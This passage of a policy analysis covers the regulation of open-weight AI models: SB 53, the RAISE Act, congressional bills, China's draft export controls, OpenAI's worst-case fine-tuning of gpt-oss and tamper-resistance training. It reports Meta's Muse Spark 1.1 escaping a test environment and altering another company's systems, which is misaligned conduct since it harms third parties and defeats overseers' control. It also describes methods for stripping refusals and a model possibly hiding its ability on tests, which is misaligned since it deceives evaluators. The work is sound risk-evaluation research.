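Two months before the veto, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had advised the federal government not to restrict open weights for now. NTIA looked at marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and prepare to act on it, but made no recommendations for publishers.

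In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of model weights, but only for closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says the rule's exclusion for published weights was broad enough to leave most open-source development outside the controls. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of its most advanced closed model to a customer in a restricted country, but could have posted the same file on the internet without one. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, because a foreign buyer could already download something as good. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

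### What state laws ask of a publisher

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which closely fits offering weights for download.

Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy. It must then summarize the results for each model. The framework must also cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so that duty ends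 for a given model when the company publishes its weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

SB 53 doesn't specify how safe a model must be. A company could write in its framework that it tests models with their refusals removed and publishes only those below a certain level of ability, or that it relies on refusals. Either approach could comply, although outsiders could at least read which one the company chose and criticize it.

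Two of the law's definitions fit published weights badly. One type of reportable incident is an unauthorized modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. If the licence lets everyone modify the model, a criminal's fine-tuning may not count as unauthorized, so the publisher might have to report the harm only if it was catastrophic, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The other defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. The Palo Alto start-up that sells an altered GLM-5.3 has presumably used far less, so it presumably has no duties under the law.

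SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP may also leave out the strongest open models. It is ten times the EU's presumption for systemic risk, so a model could easily fall in the EU's strictest class and outside California's law. By the European Commission's rough formula, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold (10^26 ÷ (6.2 × 10^11)), more than four times the largest figure in the Commission's examples. But SB 53 counts later training, and the formula may miss a lot of the compute that Moonshot spent on it.

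New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped a publisher before release. The later version dropped that ban and follows SB 53 much more closely. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

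Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits could be useful for open-weight models because a company can't undo the release of weights, and without an audit outsiders might not learn that it skipped the tests it promised to run first.

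### Federal review and the bills in Congress

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models. Little about it is public, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association against export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and he thinks they won more than they should have. He considers the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls or some other intervention.

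The exclusion is hard to justify. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model when it escaped a misconfigured test environment and altered another company's systems, which Meta disclosed on 5 August. Meta was already planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. As MacCarthy points out, publishing a model's weights does not make it less likely to attack other websites. Reviews should still measure the abilities of open-weight models, although defenders of the exclusion can argue that anyone can strip out the safeguards a reviewer approves.

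In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer (December 2026), a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. For open-weight models, the power to block is much more useful before the weights are published than after.

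Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If "release" includes publishing weights, the bill would go further than SB 1047, which left the judgment about risk to the developer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards for a publisher to meet, but the regulator could still block the publisher's model.

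The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model before its weights were released. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would bring back the argument over derivatives. If a stranger retrained a model to attack computer networks and it did so, the stranger would have intended the attack, and a court would have to decide whether the original developer was liable.

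### The dispute after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights. Eight days later, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American exports. Officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

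The industry replied the same day with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on its website. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American lab to decline. The final list of signatories has more than 200 names.

The signatories' best argument is that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use, so they can find and fix weaknesses first, and that outsiders need to be able to inspect those models. If everyone relied on a few closed models, a breach or hidden fault in one of them would affect many people at once. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate its own break-in, which supports the claim that defenders need capable models.

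The letter describes released weights as "beyond the original developer's control" and altered versions as hard to trace or reverse, but it also calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That policy is reasonable for a hosted model, because the provider can change the model as soon as someone demonstrates a harm. By then, thousands of people may already have downloaded an open-weight model.

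Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asks instead for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that a model acts against its makers' intentions). Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

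Amodei's strongest point is that nobody knows in advance whether open access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries especially about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccinating a population takes years. He wants tests before release to settle the question. Tests can show how much a model helps someone make a virus but not how fast a country could respond, so they would settle less than he hopes. A regulator with test results would still be better placed than one relying on a general belief for or against openness.

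Amodei leaves open what should happen to a model that does badly. MacCarthy thinks mandatory reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail them. He blames the industry campaign for confusing ordinary safety duties with a ban on all open models, which he also opposes.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay from the International Center for Law & Economics, replied that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. It called for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

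Amodei acknowledges that mandatory tests would also be hard to enforce abroad. American law can easily bind Meta, but Moonshot can publish from Beijing. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and start-ups toward Chinese models without slowing China. Tests are far milder than a shutdown, but they would have some of the same effect if only American publishers had to take them. Amodei says that testing would have to be global and thinks China might agree to it out of self-interest, at least for biological weapons. MacCarthy would require every model, foreign or domestic, to comply in order to enter the American market, which would give Washington leverage.

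Despite their quarrel, the two camps both oppose a ban on open weights and want narrow legal remedies against companies that unlawfully train on the outputs of a rival's model. They differ mainly over whether a capable model should have to undergo government testing before its weights are released.

### Controls on hosts, clouds and exports

If a government can't reach a model's publisher, it can turn to the companies between the publisher and the user. The ICLE essay, which also appears in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act, and that policymakers should drop export controls that fail.

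American law could make Hugging Face and the large cloud companies drop a model that failed a review. This would work best for models too big to run at home. But Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, in China. MacCarthy compares banned models to other goods on the dark web, which ordinary companies avoid even though criminals can still find them. Takedowns would likewise reduce the number of careless or casual misusers, but a determined group would probably still get the file.

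Export controls are a poor fit for Chinese weights because they govern what leaves the United States. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software, but anyone could still lawfully download K3. To stop downloads, the government would need authority over imports. The Commerce Department has that authority for technology from foreign adversaries, and used it in 2024 to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had paying customers, though, and a free download involves no sale. The emergency law behind that authority also exempts informational materials, and anyone challenging a ban would surely argue that weights qualify.

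In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to two closed AI models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Axios reports that they stayed offline for nearly three weeks. If the weights had been public, people with copies could have kept using the models even after Anthropic shut down its own service.

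Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Amodei would apply them to chips, because he thinks China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American hardware. Chip controls take effect long before a model is published and may delay dangerous open models, but they don't affect how a company protects the models it manages to train.

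Another Just Security essay argued that controls on weights published by American companies would require developers to check who their customers were, which would end open access. People inside the United States could still misuse the models, according to the essay.

### Are weights speech?

An American publisher could also challenge a licensing rule under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which a person needs the government's permission before publishing. The nearest precedents concern computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein against export licences for encryption source code, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third agreed that code is speech but upheld an order barring a website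 from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, while a computer produces weights, which nobody can read like a program. But researchers study and discuss weights, and many scientists publish them to share their results. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

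The Supreme Court set out protections of this kind for film censorship in 1965. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly to uphold a ban, and carry the burden of proof. Applied to a system like the MONITOR Act's, these protections would keep an agency from blocking a model simply by never deciding. They would also affect what evidence the government needs. A low refusal rate alone could hardly prove that a model is dangerous to publish, since the model may be unable to give dangerous help even when it doesn't refuse. Measurements of what the model can do without its safeguards would be much more persuasive.

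Rules like SB 53 are easier to defend legally because they require disclosure but don't require permission before release. A publisher might still object that the state is forcing it to speak, but it could release its model in the meantime.

### China's draft export controls

China already sets a numerical refusal target for chatbot services. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company offering a chatbot to the public in China must test it on at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of them. Much of the forbidden content is political. The company can add filters to meet the target and keep them in place. A company that only publishes weights offers no such service, so the target doesn't apply to it directly.

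On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would cover model weights. Their draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft's annex item by item, a large model would be restricted if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China calls its core data.

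Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, so its size alone would bring it under the draft controls. The other leading Chinese open models have a trillion or fewer and would be covered only if they met one of the other tests. Several of them could meet the ranking test. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the rankings may concern performance, use or efficiency and that the draft doesn't name any. By Mozilla's count, Chinese companies built seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August, so a ranking by use could restrict models that are far below the compute and size limits.

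A restriction would mean little more than paperwork for someone publishing weights. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, carried by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), the commerce ministry lists open-source release among the cases that qualify for automatic licences, which it says exporters would get more or less on filing. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, so the draft would not affect the copies of K3 that people have downloaded since July.

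Exporters have also had to register since 16 October, before the catalogue is final. A week later, the Chinese AI company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. State media reported that both MiniMax and DeepSeek had clearance to take their models abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). As the ministry describes them, neither registration nor an automatic licence depends on how well a model resists misuse.

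The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. It wants to keep AI under human control and to stop malicious groups from getting systems that generate and modify malware by themselves. Some entries in the draft fit that aim. They would ban exports of technology for AI-driven malware and restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

Most of the rest better fits a policy of keeping advanced technology at home. The list covers chip design and large computing clusters as well as models. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for protecting a lead but not for preventing harm, because a model that can attack a hospital's network is still dangerous after better models appear. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from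 Chinese state media, describes the purpose as preventing the outflow of core technologies, and one professor it interviewed spoke of stopping foreigners from "cherry-picking" them. According to EconoTimes, Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that China would rather sell foreigners the use of its models than let the research behind them leave the country.

The draft does not restrict foreign access through an API, app or website, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes. That is consistent with either protecting China's best technology or preventing misuse, since the company keeps the weights and can monitor what customers ask. The draft's lenient treatment of open-source release fits neither purpose well. A government pursuing either one would scrutinize open release most, because it gives everyone the whole model. The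 ministry says it wants to encourage open-source development and cooperation, and Chinese companies have gained many foreign users by publishing weights.

The ban on AI-driven malware technology could still greatly affect publishers, depending on how officials interpret it. GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on software without human help. If the ban covers general models with that ability, Chinese companies could not publish them at all, even if they had trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and China would have a stricter rule on dangerous open weights than any American law in force. If it covers only tools made for writing malware, it would hardly affect these companies. The promise of automatic licences for open-source releases makes the narrower interpretation more likely.

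## Can a model be tested before release as if its safeguards were already gone?

A developer can test a model as if its safeguards were gone by removing them itself before publishing the weights. It trains the model to stop refusing, trains it in a dangerous skill with the resources of a strong team, and measures what it can then do. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The result still applies after release because it describes a model that attackers could make from the published weights. But testers may achieve less than attackers later do, and the developer still has to decide how much dangerous ability is too much. OpenAI decided this partly by comparing gpt-oss with models already public, a method that can let dangerous ability build up over many releases that each add a little.

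### Why the result outlasts the release

Suppose a developer sets a capability limit L, the level of dangerous ability at which it will no longer publish a model. Write c(testers) for the ability its testers get out of the model after removing the refusals and training it, and c(attackers) for the most that anyone gets out of the published weights. If the testers are at least as skilled, well equipped and persistent as the attackers, then

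c(attackers) ≤ c(testers) < L

and publication breaks neither inequality.

A refusal test can miss most of what a model can do. One of OpenAI's tests requires long written answers about the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon. The released version of gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI trained the same model to comply and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

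### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI considered this a key flaw, since a determined attacker would remove the refusals. It imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least 5,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2.

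OpenAI tested the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, in biology and cybersecurity. Its safety framework also tracks whether a model could speed up AI development itself, but OpenAI did not test for this because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to bring it to that level.

With only modest effort, OpenAI brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero through further training that rewarded compliance. This left the model's general abilities largely intact. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to use a web browser better and gave it specialist training material, some of which a novice probably could not have assembled. The table compares the resulting model with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

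| Biology test | What it asks for | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of an attack | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
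| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in 52 protocols that are not online | Lower | Significantly higher |

The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

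The cybersecurity training achieved much less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking competition exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the test. Test scores rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, four of them easy, and none could complete any network without hints. Other ways of drawing out ability added at most four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group could do that offline, for example when searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

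OpenAI says the gain was small because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking exercises and had already had extensive general training. The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. So for this model, the cheapest part of the test revealed most of the danger, and a developer that can't afford a million-dollar exercise could still learn a lot by testing a version without refusals. A model with less training before release might gain more from the extra practice.

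OpenAI said the findings contributed to its decision to publish, for two reasons. The first was that the altered model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level in its framework at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The margin was narrower than this suggests, because weeks earlier OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The second was that the release would add little risk beyond that of existing models, since on most biology tests some public model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

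OpenAI didn't fine-tune its competitors' models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so it understated their worst-case risk. This makes its finding of a small marginal risk more believable, since testing the models equally would probably have narrowed the gap between them and gpt-oss. It doesn't make the absolute comparison more believable, because that depends on whether OpenAI elicited gpt-oss's full capabilities.

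In the paper, OpenAI thanks SecureBio, the testing organization METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang for feedback, but doesn't say what it changed as a result. Readers can see SecureBio's scores but not whether the reviewers thought the attempt was strong enough, which matters more.

### Developers that publish without such a test

OpenAI wrote that it had little earlier work on open releases to draw on. Özcan and colleagues report that its competitors DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders could not check.

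Researchers have started doing similar work on specialized biology models, which learn from genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, describes a framework called BioRiskEval that tests whether fine-tuning can recover dangerous abilities in these models. It also looks for dangerous knowledge that remains in a model's internal layers, which a test of the model's answers could miss. But outsiders can run tests like these only after a model is published, too late for a bad result to stop the release.

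### Meta's decisions about Muse Spark

Meta's recent releases show how much it matters whether a developer expects to keep a model's weights private. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and offered outside companies only a private preview, which led Fortune (2026) to call the model even more proprietary than its paid rivals. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, concluded that the model would be "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards. Under Meta's framework, this means the company couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario, such as a small group with modest skills succeeding at complex weapons work. Meta then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" because of its safeguards. The model refuses dangerous requests, and Meta's systems detect persistent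 misuse and watch for suspicious patterns over long periods.

The conclusion covers only the version that Meta runs in its own app, since someone with the weights could bypass both the monitoring and the refusals. Publishing Muse Spark would therefore have released something close to the unprotected model that Meta had rated high risk, so under Meta's own framework the model was not fit for open release in that form. Meta also did not test malicious fine-tuning, reasoning that users would not have the weights. That was reasonable for a closed model, but it means the high-risk rating may understate what an attacker could do with a published one.

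In its 9 July evaluation report on the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) again found high risk before safeguards, now in cybersecurity as well, and again released the model because of its safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta openly released a small model in August, and The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push* describes Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 too.

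Meta released the model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model received extra safety training and met the thresholds that Meta's framework requires for release. The announcement mentions no test in which Meta trained the model to stop refusing requests or to gain a dangerous skill. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report.

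The announcement doesn't explain how a successor to two high-risk models met the thresholds once Meta could no longer monitor its use. Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge, or found that version 1.2 was less capable in these fields than it had feared. If the extra refusal training made the difference, the model met the thresholds because of a safeguard that other people can undo. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces tools for the methods needed to do so, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). OpenAI used reinforcement learning to alter gpt-oss. Hospitals and software firms have good uses for these tools, but attackers can also use them instead of building their own.

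When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, it would not say whether it would open the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### Judging each model against the last

A developer making a marginal-risk argument compares its new model with what people can already get. If a criminal can download an equally capable model today, withholding the new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its closed models because it could do so little after release.

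Meta's April report contains the figures for such an argument. Meta tested Muse Spark and three open-weight models, which it labels only A, B and C, on practical obstacles that someone planning a chemical or biological attack would have to overcome. A higher score means more ability.

| Obstacles | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
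| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Muse Spark averages 69.6 and model A 67.2. On these figures alone, Meta could have argued that publishing Muse Spark would add little risk, except perhaps in chemistry. Yet Meta rated the unprotected model high risk. Both judgments can be correct, because a small difference between two models doesn't show whether they are already dangerous.

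The comparison becomes riskier when companies repeat it. Suppose dangerous ability is scored from 0 to 100, experts agree that a public model should stay below 60, and the best public model scores 30. Each developer may release a model that scores up to 5 points above the best public one. The sixth release can then reach 60 and the seventh 65, though every developer followed the rule. They may not notice the trend. OpenAI says that some of its tests have margins of error several points wide, so each developer could truthfully report that its model was within the margin of error of the previous one.

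The baseline appears to have risen in practice. In 2024, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical and biological weapons than openly available information did. In August 2025, OpenAI found the altered gpt-oss comparable to o3 in biology, and by April 2026 Meta was rating its own model as high risk when it had no safeguards. Models have also become better at hacking. No version of gpt-oss could complete an easy simulated network without hints, but less than a year later Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network in one attempt out of ten. The networks were different, but the improvement is clear.

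OpenAI recognized the problem in its own method, warning that a series of open releases could gradually push public models to high or critical levels without any single large jump. It said developers should therefore also consider absolute risk. Özcan and colleagues make a related complaint, that a release decision tied to a company's internal framework and made without outside oversight relies on a standard that can change.

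Defenders of the marginal comparison can rightly reply that a public model changes what the next one adds. Someone who already has model A gains nothing from a second model that is equally good at the same things, and blocking the second release will not remove A from anyone's computer. A regulator that ignores this may punish a careful company for a competitor's earlier recklessness.

But the reply holds only if the two models are equivalent, and similar scores don't establish that. OpenAI notes that models may also differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune, and in how often they make things up. Meta says Muse Spark Open is the first model in its class that can run on two desktop computers. If a larger model with the same score needs a rented data center, a cloud company can refuse to serve its users, but it can't stop someone from running Muse Spark Open at home. In that case, the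 new release adds risk even though its scores are no higher.

The reply also lets the least careful publisher set the standard, because once it releases a dangerous model, every competitor can point to that model as the baseline. One remedy is to measure added risk against the models that were public on a fixed date, so that small increases add up. Another is to allow marginal-risk arguments only below a fixed capability limit. If public models are already above the limit, blocking an equivalent one achieves little, and the government would do better to help people defend themselves. But the limit has failed in that case, and its failure doesn't justify releasing a stronger model.

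### What the testers can miss

The inequality c(attackers) ≤ c(testers) depends on testers trying hard enough, and OpenAI lists several ways in which its own testing may have fallen short. Its hacking exercises included no real, previously unknown software flaws. It gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers have improved results by dividing the work among several cooperating copies of a model. It had also removed some dangerous material from the original training data, and an attacker might get more out of the model by training it on that material. A developer that wants to publish has little incentive to test much more thoroughly, since a stronger attempt can only make its model look more dangerous.

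Techniques also keep improving after the test, while the weights stay available. Someone can connect a model from August 2025 to tools from December 2026, and it will do more than it did when the developer tested it. The developer can repeat the test with the new tools, but can then only warn people about the results. Before release, the developer therefore has to guess how much the model will gain and leave room for that below the limit. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must include such a margin in the capability tiers they set for themselves.

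The tests are often poor substitutes for the harm people worry about. In Meta's results, Muse Spark scored 89.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.1 on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge. On Cybench, where the model has to solve hacking exercises, Muse Spark scored 65.4 and Claude 93.0. The models would have seemed equally dangerous on the knowledge test alone. Biology is harder still, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a working weapon, so testers mostly use harmless laboratory problems instead.

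A low score on a practical test is better evidence of a model's real-world ability than a high one. OpenAI says that a model that does badly on simulated networks is probably missing skills that a real attack needs, while one that does well may still fail against a defended company. A developer can therefore rely more on worst-case testing when the model does badly, provided that the testers really tried and the developer has checked that the model performed as well as it could. Meta found that Muse Spark expressed suspicion of being tested in 19.8% of attempts at public benchmarks and 2.0% of attempts at Meta's internal ones. It found too little evidence to conclude that the model was deliberately doing worse on tests of dangerous ability, but could not rule out that the model was capable enough to hide this.

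A worst-case test produces the model that the developer fears someone else will make, so the developer has to guard it closely. OpenAI kept its altered weights private and described its methods only in general terms. This is the right choice, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment to see whether a stronger attempt would have found more.

Trusted testers can work under confidentiality, as they already do for some closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of that model with no biological safeguards in or around its weights. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It found that an early version with the outer filters off rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that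 refused all such requests.

For an open-weight model, that correction would matter much less than the results from the version without safeguards, which show what a downloaded copy could do once someone altered it. Testers would also need permission to fine-tune the model and enough time to do it well. They would need to finish before the developer promises a release date, because everyone is under pressure to interpret a finding generously when it arrives four days before launch.

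### Releasing in stages

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can offer the model through its own servers first. During that time it can watch for misuse, give outside testers access, and let software companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their products. It can also stop before publishing the weights. Moonshot's eleven-day delay with Kimi K3 left little time to act on what AISI and CAISI had found.

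Meta waits longer and releases the weights of older versions. It had launched Muse Spark 1.3 by 2 September, six weeks before it released the weights of 1.2. When the 1.2 weights came out, defenders could use a stronger model than attackers could download, if they had access to it and it was good at defensive work.

*Beyond the Binary* argues for a more formal version of staged release, with tiers of access in which a developer can release a model more openly once it has rigorously assessed the risks and demonstrated safety. It found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Without one, a company can call its release staged even if nothing that happened in the first stage could have prevented the second.

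Releasing a model in stages can't replace worst-case testing. Logs from a hosted model record only what people try while filters and account bans are in place, and a careful criminal may wait for the weights. A month with little misuse on the developer's servers is therefore weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe. A worst-case result is much stronger evidence, and the waiting period is most useful if outsiders spend it trying to beat that result. If they get the model past the limit, the developer can withhold the weights.

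### A duty to test and a limit on the result

A lawmaker can require worst-case testing without setting a limit. This would be a process duty, like the mandatory tests Amodei proposes. An inspector would check what kind of attacker the developer assumed, how much the developer spent on the test, whether it removed the model's refusals and trained the skill being tested, and whether outsiders examined the work.

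Adding a capability limit makes the testing duty an outcome-based requirement too. The rule might bar a developer from publishing a model if the altered version gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Both parts are necessary, because a developer could satisfy the limit alone by testing feebly, and a testing duty alone would let it ignore the result.

A capability limit has a bigger downside than a robustness target because it can block useful skills. A model that finds software flaws helps a hospital's security staff as well as its attackers. If the model were very good at this, the limit would keep its weights private, so the hospital would have to use it through a provider that might refuse its requests, as happened to Hugging Face when it investigated its own break-in. The argument for a limit is stronger in biology, since far fewer people need help with the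 most dangerous work and, as Amodei points out, vaccination takes years.

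## Can open-weight models be made to resist tampering?

Developers can make open-weight models harder to tamper with, but nobody has shown that such a model can hold out against a patient, well-funded group. The best results come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In 2025, models trained this way withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier defenses. Most attempts to harden a finished model have failed when other researchers tested them. None of these methods does much to prevent cyberattacks, because a model's hacking skill is hard to separate from its ability to program.

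Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard survives. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly, based on a small batch of examples. Ordinary refusals rarely survive more than a few dozen steps. Much of the research therefore tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model instead, and tests for it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover expert knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself. Each has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing about the subject scores about 25%.

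### Rehearsing the attack

One way to harden a finished model is to attack it repeatedly during training and train it to withstand the attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced the main example, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The first stage suppressed dangerous knowledge in a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion weights by training it until its internal activity on dangerous text looked random. Fine-tuning can quickly reverse such suppression, so a second stage reinforced it.

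The second stage has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the computer plays the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps. In the outer loop, it checks how well the altered copy handles that text, then adjusts the original model so that the next attack will achieve less. The same adjustment has to preserve the original's ordinary abilities. The outer loop runs 750 times with a varying set of simulated attackers. If θ stands for the original model's weights, the training looks for the θ that minimizes

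λ₁ × (average of D(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × R(θ)

D is low when the attacked copy is still useless on the dangerous subject. R is low when the original still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on such text has barely changed. The two λs set the weight of each term, and for biology D counted four times as much as R.

The choice of D mattered a great deal. Earlier work had rewarded high error in the attacked copy, but a model trained that way learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy assigns similar probabilities to many possible next words. With this change, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout its 64 steps.

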